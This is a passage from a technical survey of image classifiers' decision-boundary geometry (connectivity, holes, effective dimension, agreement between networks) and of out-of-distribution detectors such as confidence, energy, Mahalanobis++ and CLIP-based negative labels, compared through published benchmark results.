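They also followed one direction outward from a single 4, increasing ε well beyond what an attack needs. The logits changed along nearly straight segments, as expected in a piecewise linear network, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Testing only an image from the far end of that range would therefore show that at least one boundary lies between it and the original 4, but not where.

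### How many directions lead to a boundary

A single attack finds one nearby boundary point. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for up to 50 around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, ten from each class, all of which the networks labelled correctly. For each photograph, they first searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then repeatedly searched for the smallest such change at right angles to all the previous ones. They did this for a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, each trained both in the ordinary way and with adversarial training.

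The table shows how many of the 100 photographs had a boundary within a given distance in the first and tenth directions. The counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for the ResNet-50.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarial training, 1st | Adversarial training, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
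| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A distance of 0.25 amounts to changing every colour value by about one brightness level out of 255. For the ordinary network, the decision boundary was therefore nearly as close in the tenth direction as in the first. The distances kept rising slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction.

Finding 50 such directions would be impossible if the boundaries were flat, so the boundaries must bend around the photograph. In a linear classifier with ten classes, an image's class region has at most nine boundaries, and a direction at right angles to all nine weight differences never reaches any of them. An exact search would therefore stop after nine directions at most.

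Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random combinations of the directions they had found, and the boundary usually did not move far away between those directions. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or sharp spikes. However, they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. In the ordinary network, this could leave as few as 40% of the combinations, and the discarded ones may well have had more distant boundaries.

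These short distances apply to directions chosen by a search. If the closest point on a flat boundary is 0.25 units away, a random direction that leads towards the boundary typically reaches it after about 20 units, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost at right angles to any given one. For comparison, a black image of this size is 28 units from a mid-grey one. A photograph can therefore be very close to a boundary and still keep its label when a lot of random noise is added.

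Paiton and colleagues measured how sharply the boundaries bend in versions of ResNet-50 with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU. At each point they examined, the boundary curved towards the photograph in some directions and away from it in others. It bent much more sharply along the directions their search had found than along random ones. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, and the differences between the two network designs were small compared with this effect.

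In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found that boundaries near photographs are almost flat in most directions, and that different photographs share the few strongly curved ones. They identified 200 such directions from 100 CIFAR-10 training images, then measured what fraction of the length of various image changes lay within them. The fraction was 0.25 for random noise, about what 200 out of 3,072 directions would give by chance. It was 0.64 and 0.60 for adversarial changes in two networks, but only about 0.1 for the difference between two photographs. These results fit the idea of shared directions, and they also mean that moving from one photograph towards another mostly avoids the directions in which labels change fastest.

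### Which classes lie across the nearest boundaries

The 50 directions also show which classes surround a photograph. Paiton and colleagues measured the mix of classes by its entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same wrong class and rises as the directions are spread more evenly over more classes. The table gives some of their per-class results and the averages over all ten classes.

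| Class of the photograph | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial training | WideResNet, ordinary | WideResNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Average of all ten | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

In the ResNet-50, adversarial training made the mix more even for every class except birds and ships. The effect was weaker in the WideResNet, where it held for six of the ten classes, and the result for cats was reversed. The classes next to a photograph therefore depend on how the network was trained, and probably on its design. With only ten photographs per class, small differences may be due to chance.

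Paiton and colleagues conclude that neighbouring classes match semantic similarity less closely after adversarial training. Entropy can't establish this, because it measures how evenly the directions are divided among classes, not whether those classes are related. Their example images also partly contradict the conclusion. The changes that made the adversarially trained network classify a ship as a car looked something like wheels, while those that fooled the ordinary network were hard to see.

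These results apply only to the immediate surroundings of correctly labelled photographs. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available, and the search doesn't guarantee that each is the closest one remaining. The results also don't predict the label of a distant image, because the region just across a boundary may extend only a short way.

### Whether a class region is in one piece

A classifier can give a fooling image and a photograph the same label although they look nothing alike. The two images might lie in one connected region or in separate regions. Fawzi and colleagues tested which is the case by trying to link pairs of images with a path along which the label never changes.

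Their program first checks points along the straight line between the two images. If the label changes anywhere, the program takes the midpoint, moves it back into the region if it lies outside, using the smallest change it can find, and repeats the procedure on each half. The result is a chain of short straight segments.

They ran it on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

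1. two photographs with the same label
2. a photograph, and a picture of something else altered to get the same label
3. a photograph, and random noise altered to get the same label

The program found a path for every pair, and the paths were nearly straight. The third kind matters most here because it links photographs to noise that an optimiser has altered until the classifier assigns it to the same class.

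The evidence supports a narrower claim than Fawzi and colleagues' conclusion that each class has a single connected region. No failures in 1,000 pairs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3% for pairs of that kind, and other kinds of image could behave differently. The program checks only sample points, so it could miss a very thin strip of another class. Because a path has no width, two large areas joined by a very thin connection would pass the test as easily as one solid block, so finding a path gives no information about the region's volume.

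The result weakens the earlier evidence that nearly blank images scoring highly for a class lie in isolated pockets. When Gupta and colleagues blended these images into photographs of the class, the class score usually fell sharply partway. But blending follows a straight line, and a bent path might have stayed inside the class region. Nobody has reported running the path-finding program on those images.

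Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found the same kind of connection in their network for ships and airplanes. For 89% of pairs of correctly labelled ships, the straight line between them stayed in the ship region, and chains of such lines connected all the ships in the test set. They describe the region as star-shaped, which would require a single point that can be joined to every other point in the region by a straight line that stays inside it. The figures for pairs of ships don't establish that such a point exists.

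In any linear classifier, including one that applies the nearest-class-mean rule to pixels, every class region is convex, so a mixture of images from one region always stays in that region. Fawzi and colleagues found that mixtures of two images with the same ImageNet label kept that label only about 80% of the time, and that mixtures of five or more usually lost it. The networks they tested therefore can't be applying the nearest-class-mean rule, or any other linear rule, to pixels. They could still apply such a rule in feature space, because a straight line between two images in pixel space usually becomes a curve there.

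### Whether regions have holes

A region can be in one piece and still have a hole, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for holes by making loops and trying to fill them in. They made each loop by joining four photographs with the same label, using the kind of path Fawzi and colleagues used. A program then stretched a surface across the loop and checked labels at points on it. Wherever it found a wrong label, it divided that patch into four and moved any new corners with wrong labels back into the region. It accepted a patch once all the points it checked had the right label, or once the corners had the right label and differed by no more than about half a brightness level per pixel.

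The program filled all 6,000 loops tested, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers, but it had to divide most of the surfaces. In DenseNet-121, only 6.5% of loops passed with the first, undivided patch, compared with 41.5% in Swin-T, a transformer.

A test that always succeeds may be too easy, so Swaminathan and Akgün tried theirs on an artificial region with a known hole. The program detected the hole, by failing to fill loops around it, when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness level, but missed it when the radius was a quarter of a level or less. They also compared trained CIFAR-100 networks with networks whose weights were still random. The program filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in the random ones before reaching its limit on subdivision. Training thus seems to make the regions simpler, though the researchers had to alter the random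 networks to run the test. Without the alteration, one random network gave all 10,000 test photographs the same label, which suggests that a network can have a default class before any training.

The results do not rule out other kinds of gap. An island of another class inside a region would not stop the program from filling a loop, because the surface can go around it, just as a soap film on a hoop can bulge past a ball floating in the middle. Only an obstacle that extends through nearly all the dimensions, like a floor-to-ceiling pole through the hoop, can block every surface. All the loops also started from photographs, and for each class the researchers used the first four that qualified rather than a random sample. The parts of a region that contain only noise or fooling images remain untested.

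In a closer check of two surfaces, 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label. The other six were all inside patches that had passed because they were small. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore claim only that the regions appear to have no holes at the resolution they tested.

### Searching random slices of the input space

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) tested how easily a search can reach a class from an image of a different class. They took a training image and picked d random directions, which together form a d-dimensional slice of the input space. An optimiser then changed the image only within that slice, trying to raise the probability of the target class as far as possible. They repeated this for different values of d, with ten random slices for each, and estimated the d at which the probability typically reached 50%.

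In three dimensions, a random line usually meets a plane but misses another line. More generally, two flat sets with a and b dimensions usually meet in a D-dimensional space if a + b is at least D. So if random slices start to meet a class region once they have d dimensions, the region behaves like a flat set with D − d dimensions. Fort and colleagues call D − d the region's effective dimension.

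For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension of each of the ten class regions was above 3,000, out of a possible 3,072, so changing a training image along fewer than 72 random directions was enough to make the network confidently assign it to any chosen class. The photographs in a typical CIFAR-10 class vary along far fewer directions, with about 98 accounting for 90% of the variation.

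A class region can have a high effective dimension and still fill a tiny share of the space. For example, suppose the region is a cone of directions from the starting image, and a random 72-dimensional slice through that image meets it about half the time. In 3,072 dimensions, the cone's sides are about 81 degrees from its axis. Almost every random direction is within a few degrees of perpendicular to the axis, so the chance that one falls inside the cone is roughly 1 in 10^17. An optimiser can easily reach such a region, even though random sampling would almost never find it. This explains how the truck class in Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network could be a single optimised step from noise images and yet contain almost none of them.

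Fort and colleagues found that a search needed fewer directions in networks that had wider layers or were trained on more images, and more directions in networks trained on shuffled labels. Networks with higher effective dimensions were also less affected by noise and other corruptions. In these comparisons, the better classifiers had confident regions that were easier to reach from photographs of other classes. These are correlations and don't show that larger regions cause better performance. The method also doesn't keep pixel values within the valid range, so some of the images it finds may be impossible to store in a file.

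Measuring volume directly is very difficult, because a grid with 100 steps in each of n dimensions has 100^n points. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the size of the boundary instead. They draw random points and use the fast gradient sign method to check whether each has a boundary within a short distance. The fraction of points that do is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface volume, the high-dimensional counterpart of area. Smaller boundaries went with higher accuracy in convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the relationship was less stable in fully connected networks.

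Their method can sample the whole input space as well as the region around the training data, but its check for nearby boundaries is less reliable far from the data. In networks trained for a long time, the gradient there is often so close to zero that the attack can miss a nearby boundary. The area of a boundary also doesn't determine how much space each class occupies. A flat sheet across the middle of a box has the same area as a parallel sheet near one end, but only the middle sheet divides the box into equal halves.

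### Whether networks agree away from photographs

Separately trained networks should give an unfamiliar image the same label if it is near one class in a way that every good classifier recognises. Somepalli and colleagues tested this for mixtures of photographs. They chose three CIFAR-10 training images at random, took the plane through them, and recorded a network's label at 2,500 points around them in that plane. They repeated this for 500 sets of three images and calculated how often two networks gave the same label.

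The table compares networks that share a design but started from different random weights. MLP-Mixer is a design that uses neither convolutions nor attention. The altered photographs are test images that the researchers cropped, rotated, blurred or recoloured.

| Network | Agreement on test photographs | On altered photographs | On planes through three photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
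| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Agreement was about 10 to 16 percentage points lower on the planes than on test photographs, but still far above the 10% that random choices among ten classes would give. Networks of different designs agreed less. The convolutional networks had similar class regions, while the transformer, the MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network had regions that differed from the convolutional ones and from each other. On some planes, the transformer and the MLP-Mixer had an "automobile" region that none of the convolutional networks had. Training a small network to imitate a larger one also made its regions on these planes more like the larger network's, so part of the pattern can pass between networks through their outputs.

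In the same pictures, a class region can appear as several separate patches even if it is connected outside the plane, just as a flat cut through both arms of a horseshoe shows two separate pieces of metal. Somepalli and colleagues counted the patches of each class on planes for ResNet-18 networks of different widths. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, the number of patches peaked at the width where the network was barely able to fit the training set, and agreement between training runs was also lowest there. These patches may be connected outside the plane, so the counts are compatible with the paths Fawzi and colleagues found. A patch's area on a plane also doesn't indicate the region's volume in 3,072 dimensions.

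Fort and colleagues' results give indirect evidence of whether networks agree further out. They averaged the probabilities of several separately trained networks and repeated their search on random slices. The number of directions needed to reach 50% rose roughly in proportion to the number of networks, at least for small groups, whereas averaging identical networks would not have changed it. Evidently, when one network confidently assigned an image to a class, the others often did not.

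Classifiers can disagree completely on pure noise. In Somepalli and colleagues' plots of planes through three images of uniform random pixels, DenseNet labelled everything "bird", while a vision transformer trained on the same photographs labelled everything "frog" or "automobile". "Bird" was also the default class in Dai's convolutional networks, though not in Goodfellow and colleagues'. Somepalli and colleagues based their noise plots on a handful of random examples and did not calculate agreement scores for them. The plots show large areas with a single label, but not how far from the photographs those areas begin.

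## Ways for a classifier to decline, and how well they work

Suppose an ImageNet classifier labels a picture "doormat" with 95% confidence. If the picture is an ordinary photograph of something on the label list, the label is probably right, provided the classifier's confidence roughly matches its accuracy on such photographs. If the picture could be anything, the user can infer only that "doormat" scored well above the other 999 classes, which can happen with television static or a nearly black image with a few thousand altered values. The label and confidence don't show whether the picture is an ordinary photograph of something on the list.

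To abstain, a system needs a detector that gives each image x a score S(x), which tends to be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and compares it with a threshold λ. The detector accepts the image if S(x) is at least λ and rejects it otherwise (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026, *One Model, Many Behaviors*). An accepted image keeps the class the network chose, so a detector can withhold a wrong label but cannot correct it.

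### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually set the threshold λ so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar test images, then report the share of unfamiliar images it accepts. This share is called the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, and lower is better. The other common measure, AUROC, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

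Results can be similar on AUROC but differ on FPR@95. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested one network on several sets of unfamiliar photographs and reported the best of 21 detectors for each measure. On two of the sets, the best AUROC was almost the same, at 83% and 84%, but the best FPR@95 was 48% on one and 65% on the other.

Neither measure depends on how often unfamiliar images turn up, but a user's error rate does. Krumpl and colleagues' formal setting describes the incoming images as a mixture in which an unknown share π is unfamiliar. If a detector accepts 95% of familiar images and a share F of unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar share of the accepted images is

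πF / (πF + 0.95(1 − π))

Every one of those images has a wrong label.

| Unfamiliar share of incoming images | Unfamiliar share of accepted images, FPR@95 of 10% | The same, FPR@95 of 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 40.6% |
| 90% | 48.6% | 86.0% |

A detector with an FPR@95 of 10%, which would look good in a published comparison, accepts 95% of familiar images and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If a faulty camera made 90% of the pictures meaningless, nearly half of the accepted ones would be meaningless. When unfamiliar images are rare, the main problem is needless refusals. If 1% of images are unfamiliar, the same detector rejects about 50 familiar images and 9 unfamiliar ones in every 1,000.

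### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence,

S(x) = max(p_1, …, p_K)

where p_k is the probability of class k. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, give an example in which a confidence of 38% was the threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs, both for a ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer. With a thousand classes, a photograph can therefore pass with a fairly low confidence.

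Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and the energy score keeps it. *BootOOD* describes this score as the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits z_1 to z_K:

S(x) = log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

An image with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a negative energy of 2.4, and one with logits of −98, −99 and −100 has a negative energy of −97.6, but the classifier's confidence is 67% for both. A threshold on energy could accept the first image and reject the second.

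This helps only if unfamiliar images have lower logits. The usual training loss doesn't directly ensure that, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Energy also fails when scaling an image far from the data keeps increasing the winning logit. In the two-class example with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), the score is 12.1 at the point (6, 10) and 60.0 at (30, 50), so the more distant point looks more familiar.

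How well a detection method works depends on the network. Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks using FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar photographs. With one vision transformer, the energy score accepted 34% of the unfamiliar photographs and the confidence score accepted 47%. With a ResNet-50 trained by a newer recipe, energy accepted 96% and confidence 72%. Over all 44 networks, the average rates were almost equal, at 53.0% for energy and 52.7% for confidence.

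### Distances in feature space

A detector can also measure how far the feature vector h is from the class means m_c. The usual choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d_c = (h − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m_c)

and the score is minus the smallest d_c. The covariance matrix Σ records how widely training features spread around their own class means in each direction. If the features vary independently, d_c is the sum of their squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. A deviation of 1 then counts as 1 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but as 100 for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1.

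Choosing the class with the smallest d_c assigns every image to some class, as the plain nearest-class-mean rule does. A detector can abstain because it also compares the distance with a threshold. In the first nearest-mean example, the feature vector was 999,999 units from the closest mean, so any reasonable threshold would reject it.

Short feature vectors cause the opposite error. Over the training images, d_c for an image's own class averages the number of features, because each direction contributes 1 on average. Suppose a network has 1,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and its class means have length 20. A training image is then typically at a squared distance of about 1,000 from its class mean, but a feature vector of all zeros is at only 400, so the detector would accept it more readily than a typical training image.

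Müller and Hein found a related pattern in a SwinV2 transformer, where images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. On NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand to exclude objects from ImageNet's classes, this lowered the network's FPR@95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. Averaged over the 44 networks and five sets, it lowered the rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. One drawback is that the detector can no longer reject an image because its feature vector is too long.

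Other detectors compare an image with individual training images. A nearest-neighbour detector scales all feature vectors to length 1 and scores an image by minus the distance from its vector to the k-th closest training vector. Krumpl and colleagues tried values of k from 50 to 1,000. This method doesn't assume that each class forms a single round cluster, but it has to store and search the training features.

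A simpler score uses only the angle to the closest class mean, through the largest value of

m_c·h / (|m_c| |h|)

Some methods use the length of the feature vector as well as its direction. In a table of earlier detectors, Salehi and colleagues list CSI, which multiplies an image's cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length of its feature vector. This method can reject an image because its vector is short or points in an unusual direction, but a long enough vector can make up for an unusual direction.

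### Using the distances to all the class means

The smallest distance leaves out some information. In a network close to neural collapse, a familiar image is near one class mean and about equally far from all the others, while an unfamiliar image is often at a similar distance from every mean. *MahaVar* (2026) therefore adds the variance of the distances across classes to the Mahalanobis++ score:

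S(x) = −min d_c + α × (variance of d_1, …, d_C)

The constant α was between 0.05 and 0.1 for the three ImageNet networks in the main tests.

Suppose there are C classes and their means are ideally spread, each at a distance K from every other. A familiar image exactly at its class mean has a squared distance of 0 to that mean and K² to each of the other C − 1, so the variance of its squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C². If an image's features are at right angles to all the class means, both measured from the global mean, its distances to the class means are equal and the variance is zero.

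*MahaVar* proves that familiar images have higher variance than an unfamiliar image if the unfamiliar image's features are at a wide enough angle to every class mean. In the limit of complete collapse with ten classes, the absolute value of the cosine must be below 1/3 for every class, so each angle must be at least about 71 degrees. The proof therefore doesn't cover an image optimised so that its features point towards a class mean.

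The variance is a weak score by itself, with an average AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet. The ideal case suggests why. If the means have length R, the global mean is at the origin and all feature vectors have length 1, the variance equals

4R²|p|² / (C − 1)

where p is the part of the feature vector that lies in the space of the class means. The formula contains no information about which mean is closest. A vector pointing halfway between two means has the same variance as one pointing straight at a mean, so the detector still needs the smallest distance to tell them apart.

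The table gives results from *MahaVar*. The ImageNet results are averaged over three networks and five sets of unfamiliar photographs. The CIFAR-10 results are for a ResNet-18 and are averaged over six unfamiliar sets. Liu and Qin's angle score compares the feature vector with the weight vector of the chosen class.

| Score | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR@95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
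| Confidence | 80.8% | 66.4% | 89.9% | 51.3% |
| Energy | 73.6% | 70.2% | 90.1% | 39.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.4% | 63.1% | 91.8% | 45.7% |
| Angle, with a length filter | 85.2% | 57.4% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 66.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.8% | 47.4% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| Mahalanobis++ with variance | 88.6% | 44.7% | 91.1% | 45.6% |

Energy had the lowest FPR@95 of these scores on CIFAR-10 and the highest on ImageNet. The variance term helped in both cases, but most of the improvement over the original Mahalanobis score came from scaling the features to equal length. The gain was about 1.2 points of AUROC for the ResNet-50 and the Swin transformer but only 0.3 for ViT-B, whose 768 features are too few for a thousand evenly spread class means.

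### Training on sample outliers

Instead of adding a score to a finished network, a designer can train the network to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar images. In outlier exposure, the training loss for these examples is

−(1/K) × (log p_1 + … + log p_K)

which is lowest when every class has probability 1/K. The designer adds a multiple of this to the usual loss on labelled images. At test time, ordinary confidence can then serve as the score.

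*BootOOD* points out that the sample outliers may not resemble the images the classifier receives later, and that teaching it to handle a wide variety of them can reduce its accuracy on familiar images. CEDA had the first problem, since training on noise left a CIFAR-10 network about as confident on CIFAR-100 photographs as before.

*BootOOD* creates outliers by mixing the feature vectors of two images from different classes, λh_i + (1 − λ)h_j. During training, an added part of the network learns to place these mixtures closer to the global mean than real features. In an ideally collapsed ten-class network, the midpoint between two class means is already a third closer to the global mean than the class means are. The method targets unfamiliar images whose features fall between known classes, but the features of static may fall elsewhere.

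*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) tested a similar idea on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar images. Training on synthesised outliers lowered the FPR@95 of plain confidence from 48.2% to 26.2%. ODIN, which softens the probabilities and slightly alters the image, did worse than plain confidence on the ordinary network, with an FPR@95 of 76.2%.

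### When confidence is enough

Several results favour the simplest score, the classifier's confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many detectors did not consistently improve on it across networks. Confidence is also good at identifying familiar images that the classifier has mislabelled, which some newer scores do badly.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different recipes, separately on four kinds of unfamiliar image: similar photographs, less similar photographs, MNIST-style pictures and synthetic patterns. The table shows AUROC for three scores. GRAM measures how strongly filters respond together in each of several layers and compares this with the patterns found in training images.

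| Score | Correctly labelled against mislabelled | Correctly labelled against unfamiliar | Mislabelled against unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Confidence scores often fail to distinguish a mislabelled photograph of a known class from an unfamiliar image, but that matters only for some purposes. A user who wants to avoid wrong labels would want to reject both. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on familiar images and 1% of its inputs are unfamiliar. Out of 1,000 images, it mislabels 99 familiar and 10 unfamiliar ones. GRAM is no better than chance at finding the 99, so rejecting low-confidence images would probably prevent more errors than using GRAM.

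The confusion is a real fault for a user who wants to know whether an image shows something new. GRAM or nearest neighbours would be safer for that user, and also if most inputs were unfamiliar.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tested 22 scores on VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers and reached a similar conclusion. Scores based on class probabilities, including confidence, were best at finding ordinary mistakes on both. The best scores for detecting unfamiliar images depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the training data. For VGG-13, energy and the largest logit worked best on the most similar images, while scores based on class means, neighbours or decision boundaries did better on less similar ones. For the transformers, most of the best scores measured how much of a feature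 vector lay outside the main directions of variation in the training features.

The researchers then tried to choose detectors for a network without using any unfamiliar images. A simple model trained on VGG-13 networks used eight measurements of neural collapse to predict a shortlist of detection scores for ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score in hindsight was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score used everywhere. But on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so the method doesn't yet solve how to choose a detector.

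Unfamiliar images are not always easier to detect with a more accurate classifier. Among the networks Krumpl and colleagues tested, detection improved with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's 76%, then became slightly worse as newer training recipes raised accuracy further. They suggest that some of these recipes, such as blending pairs of training images, compress the features and bring familiar and unfamiliar images closer together.

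### Photographs of new objects

The photographs that are hardest for a classifier to decline are those that closely resemble a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 of them from ImageNet's test photographs, after an earlier relabelling project had failed to match 2,597 images to any of the thousand classes. Two annotators examined each image using reverse image search, a description from a multimodal model and examples of similar classes. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

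They combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors, and even the best combination had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. The table shows the lowest FPR@95 that any detector reached on each set with EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers.

| Unfamiliar photographs | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet photographs | 65.0% |

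The last figure comes from only 655 images, but its margin of error of about 4 points is far too small to explain the difference. How the images were selected explains more of it. People had accepted these photographs as examples of a listed class when they built ImageNet, so the set is much harder than a random collection of new objects.

Some older test sets are misleading because many of their supposedly unfamiliar photographs contain objects from known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 photographs from each set and found an object from an ImageNet class in 59.5% of the usable ones from Places and 57.0% from Species. Accepting such a photograph is correct, but it counts as an error for the detector. In some cases, removing these photographs reduced the measured FPR by more than half.

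On the cleaned set, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score still accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of photographs of doughnuts. Networks often labelled the fur seals "sea lion" and confused the doughnuts with "bagel". These labels are wrong, but they name the kind of class people would also call nearest. When a network assigns an unfamiliar object to a closely related class, the label is more informative, but the object is harder to reject.

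Images less similar to the training images are usually easier to detect. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports that the energy score had an AUROC of 75.9% for similar images and 89.5% for less similar ones on an ImageNet ResNet-50, but 80.9% and 79.8% on a network trained on CIFAR-100.

### Blank images and noise

A detector that works well on photographs can fail completely on a blank image. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones and several kinds of noise. They counted a test as failed if a detector accepted more than 10% of the images at the usual 95% threshold.

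With a ConvNeXt network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image. The confidence score and the angle score, which uses the angle to the class means, accepted none. The Mahalanobis score did reject these images on a pretrained vision transformer, so the failure depends on the combination of score and network. Across 26 networks, the Mahalanobis score failed at least two of the 17 tests on 21 or more networks, while the angle score did so on 7.

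Rejecting images by confidence was also unreliable on some patterns. On one synthetic test that wasn't a plain colour, this method accepted 0.2% of images with the transformer, 13.5% with the pretrained ConvNeXt and 60.5% with a ConvNeXt trained only on the thousand classes. The number of classes may also matter for noise. Inception-v4's average confidence of 8% for "kite" is well below the 38% threshold in Bitterwolf and colleagues' example, but the 82.5% average from Hein and colleagues' ten-class CIFAR-10 network leaves much less room for a threshold above it.

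Scaling features to equal length fixed the blank-image problem in the networks for which Müller and Hein report details. The original Mahalanobis score failed 5 of the 17 tests with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a transformer pretrained in the style of CLIP. Mahalanobis++, which adds the scaling, failed none with any of these networks. This is strong evidence that the scaling works on black images and noise, but Mahalanobis++ still had an FPR@95 of 65.0% on the mislabelled ImageNet photographs with EVA02-L.

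Krumpl and colleagues found the same dependence on a larger scale. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of training recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. A single average over all test images would hide these differences.

### Images optimised to pass

Unlike random noise, an image can be optimised to pass a detector. Gupta and colleagues' nearly blank images for DINOv3 had a higher median cosine with their chosen class mean than real photographs did. A detector that used only that cosine and accepted 95% of the photographs would accept more than half of the nearly blank images. Gupta and colleagues did not try to fool a Mahalanobis detector, which might reject these images for unusual features in other directions, but a new search could include that detector's score as a second target.

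Adversarial examples are another difficult case. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested several detectors on images altered by standard attacks. Under a strong attack that takes many small steps, AUROC was often far below 50%, meaning the detectors usually rated the altered images as more familiar than ordinary ones. The same detectors did much better against the single-step fast gradient sign method, so success against a weak attack is poor evidence of success against a stronger one.

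Meinke and colleagues' attack on ACET showed that training against a search also gives only limited protection. Their own method provides a mathematical guarantee that limits the classifier's confidence on any image within a set distance of an unfamiliar one.

### Image-text models and "none of these"

An image-text model such as CLIP lets the user add labels without retraining, including labels for things outside the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this with a method called NegLabel. For an image vector h and a label vector t, both of length 1, it computes

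a(t) = e^(h·t / 0.01)

and then the score

S(x) = (sum of a over the listed classes) / (sum of a over the listed classes and the extra labels)

Because the cosines are divided by 0.01, small differences between them change the score a lot. If an image has a cosine of 0.25 with one listed class, 0.27 with one extra label, and much lower cosines with all other labels, its score is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%.

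They tried several sets of extra labels with eight image-text models on the 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs. The first row uses the best of seven scores that needed only the listed classes.

| Extra labels | Average FPR@95, eight models | FPR@95, SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the listed classes | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the listed classes, named by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
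| The photographs' true labels | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The detector in the last row isn't usable in practice, because nobody knows in advance which new objects will turn up. But its result shows that the models' image vectors contain enough information to reject most of these photographs. The models accept so many of them because they still have to choose from a list of labels, and the longer list has no better match.

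There is less evidence on meaningless images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP, using only the class names, did well on their synthetic tests, although ordinary ImageNet classifiers beat it on photographs. Rozumnyi and colleagues used only photographs, so we can't tell from their results whether static would match a listed class or one of the extra labels.

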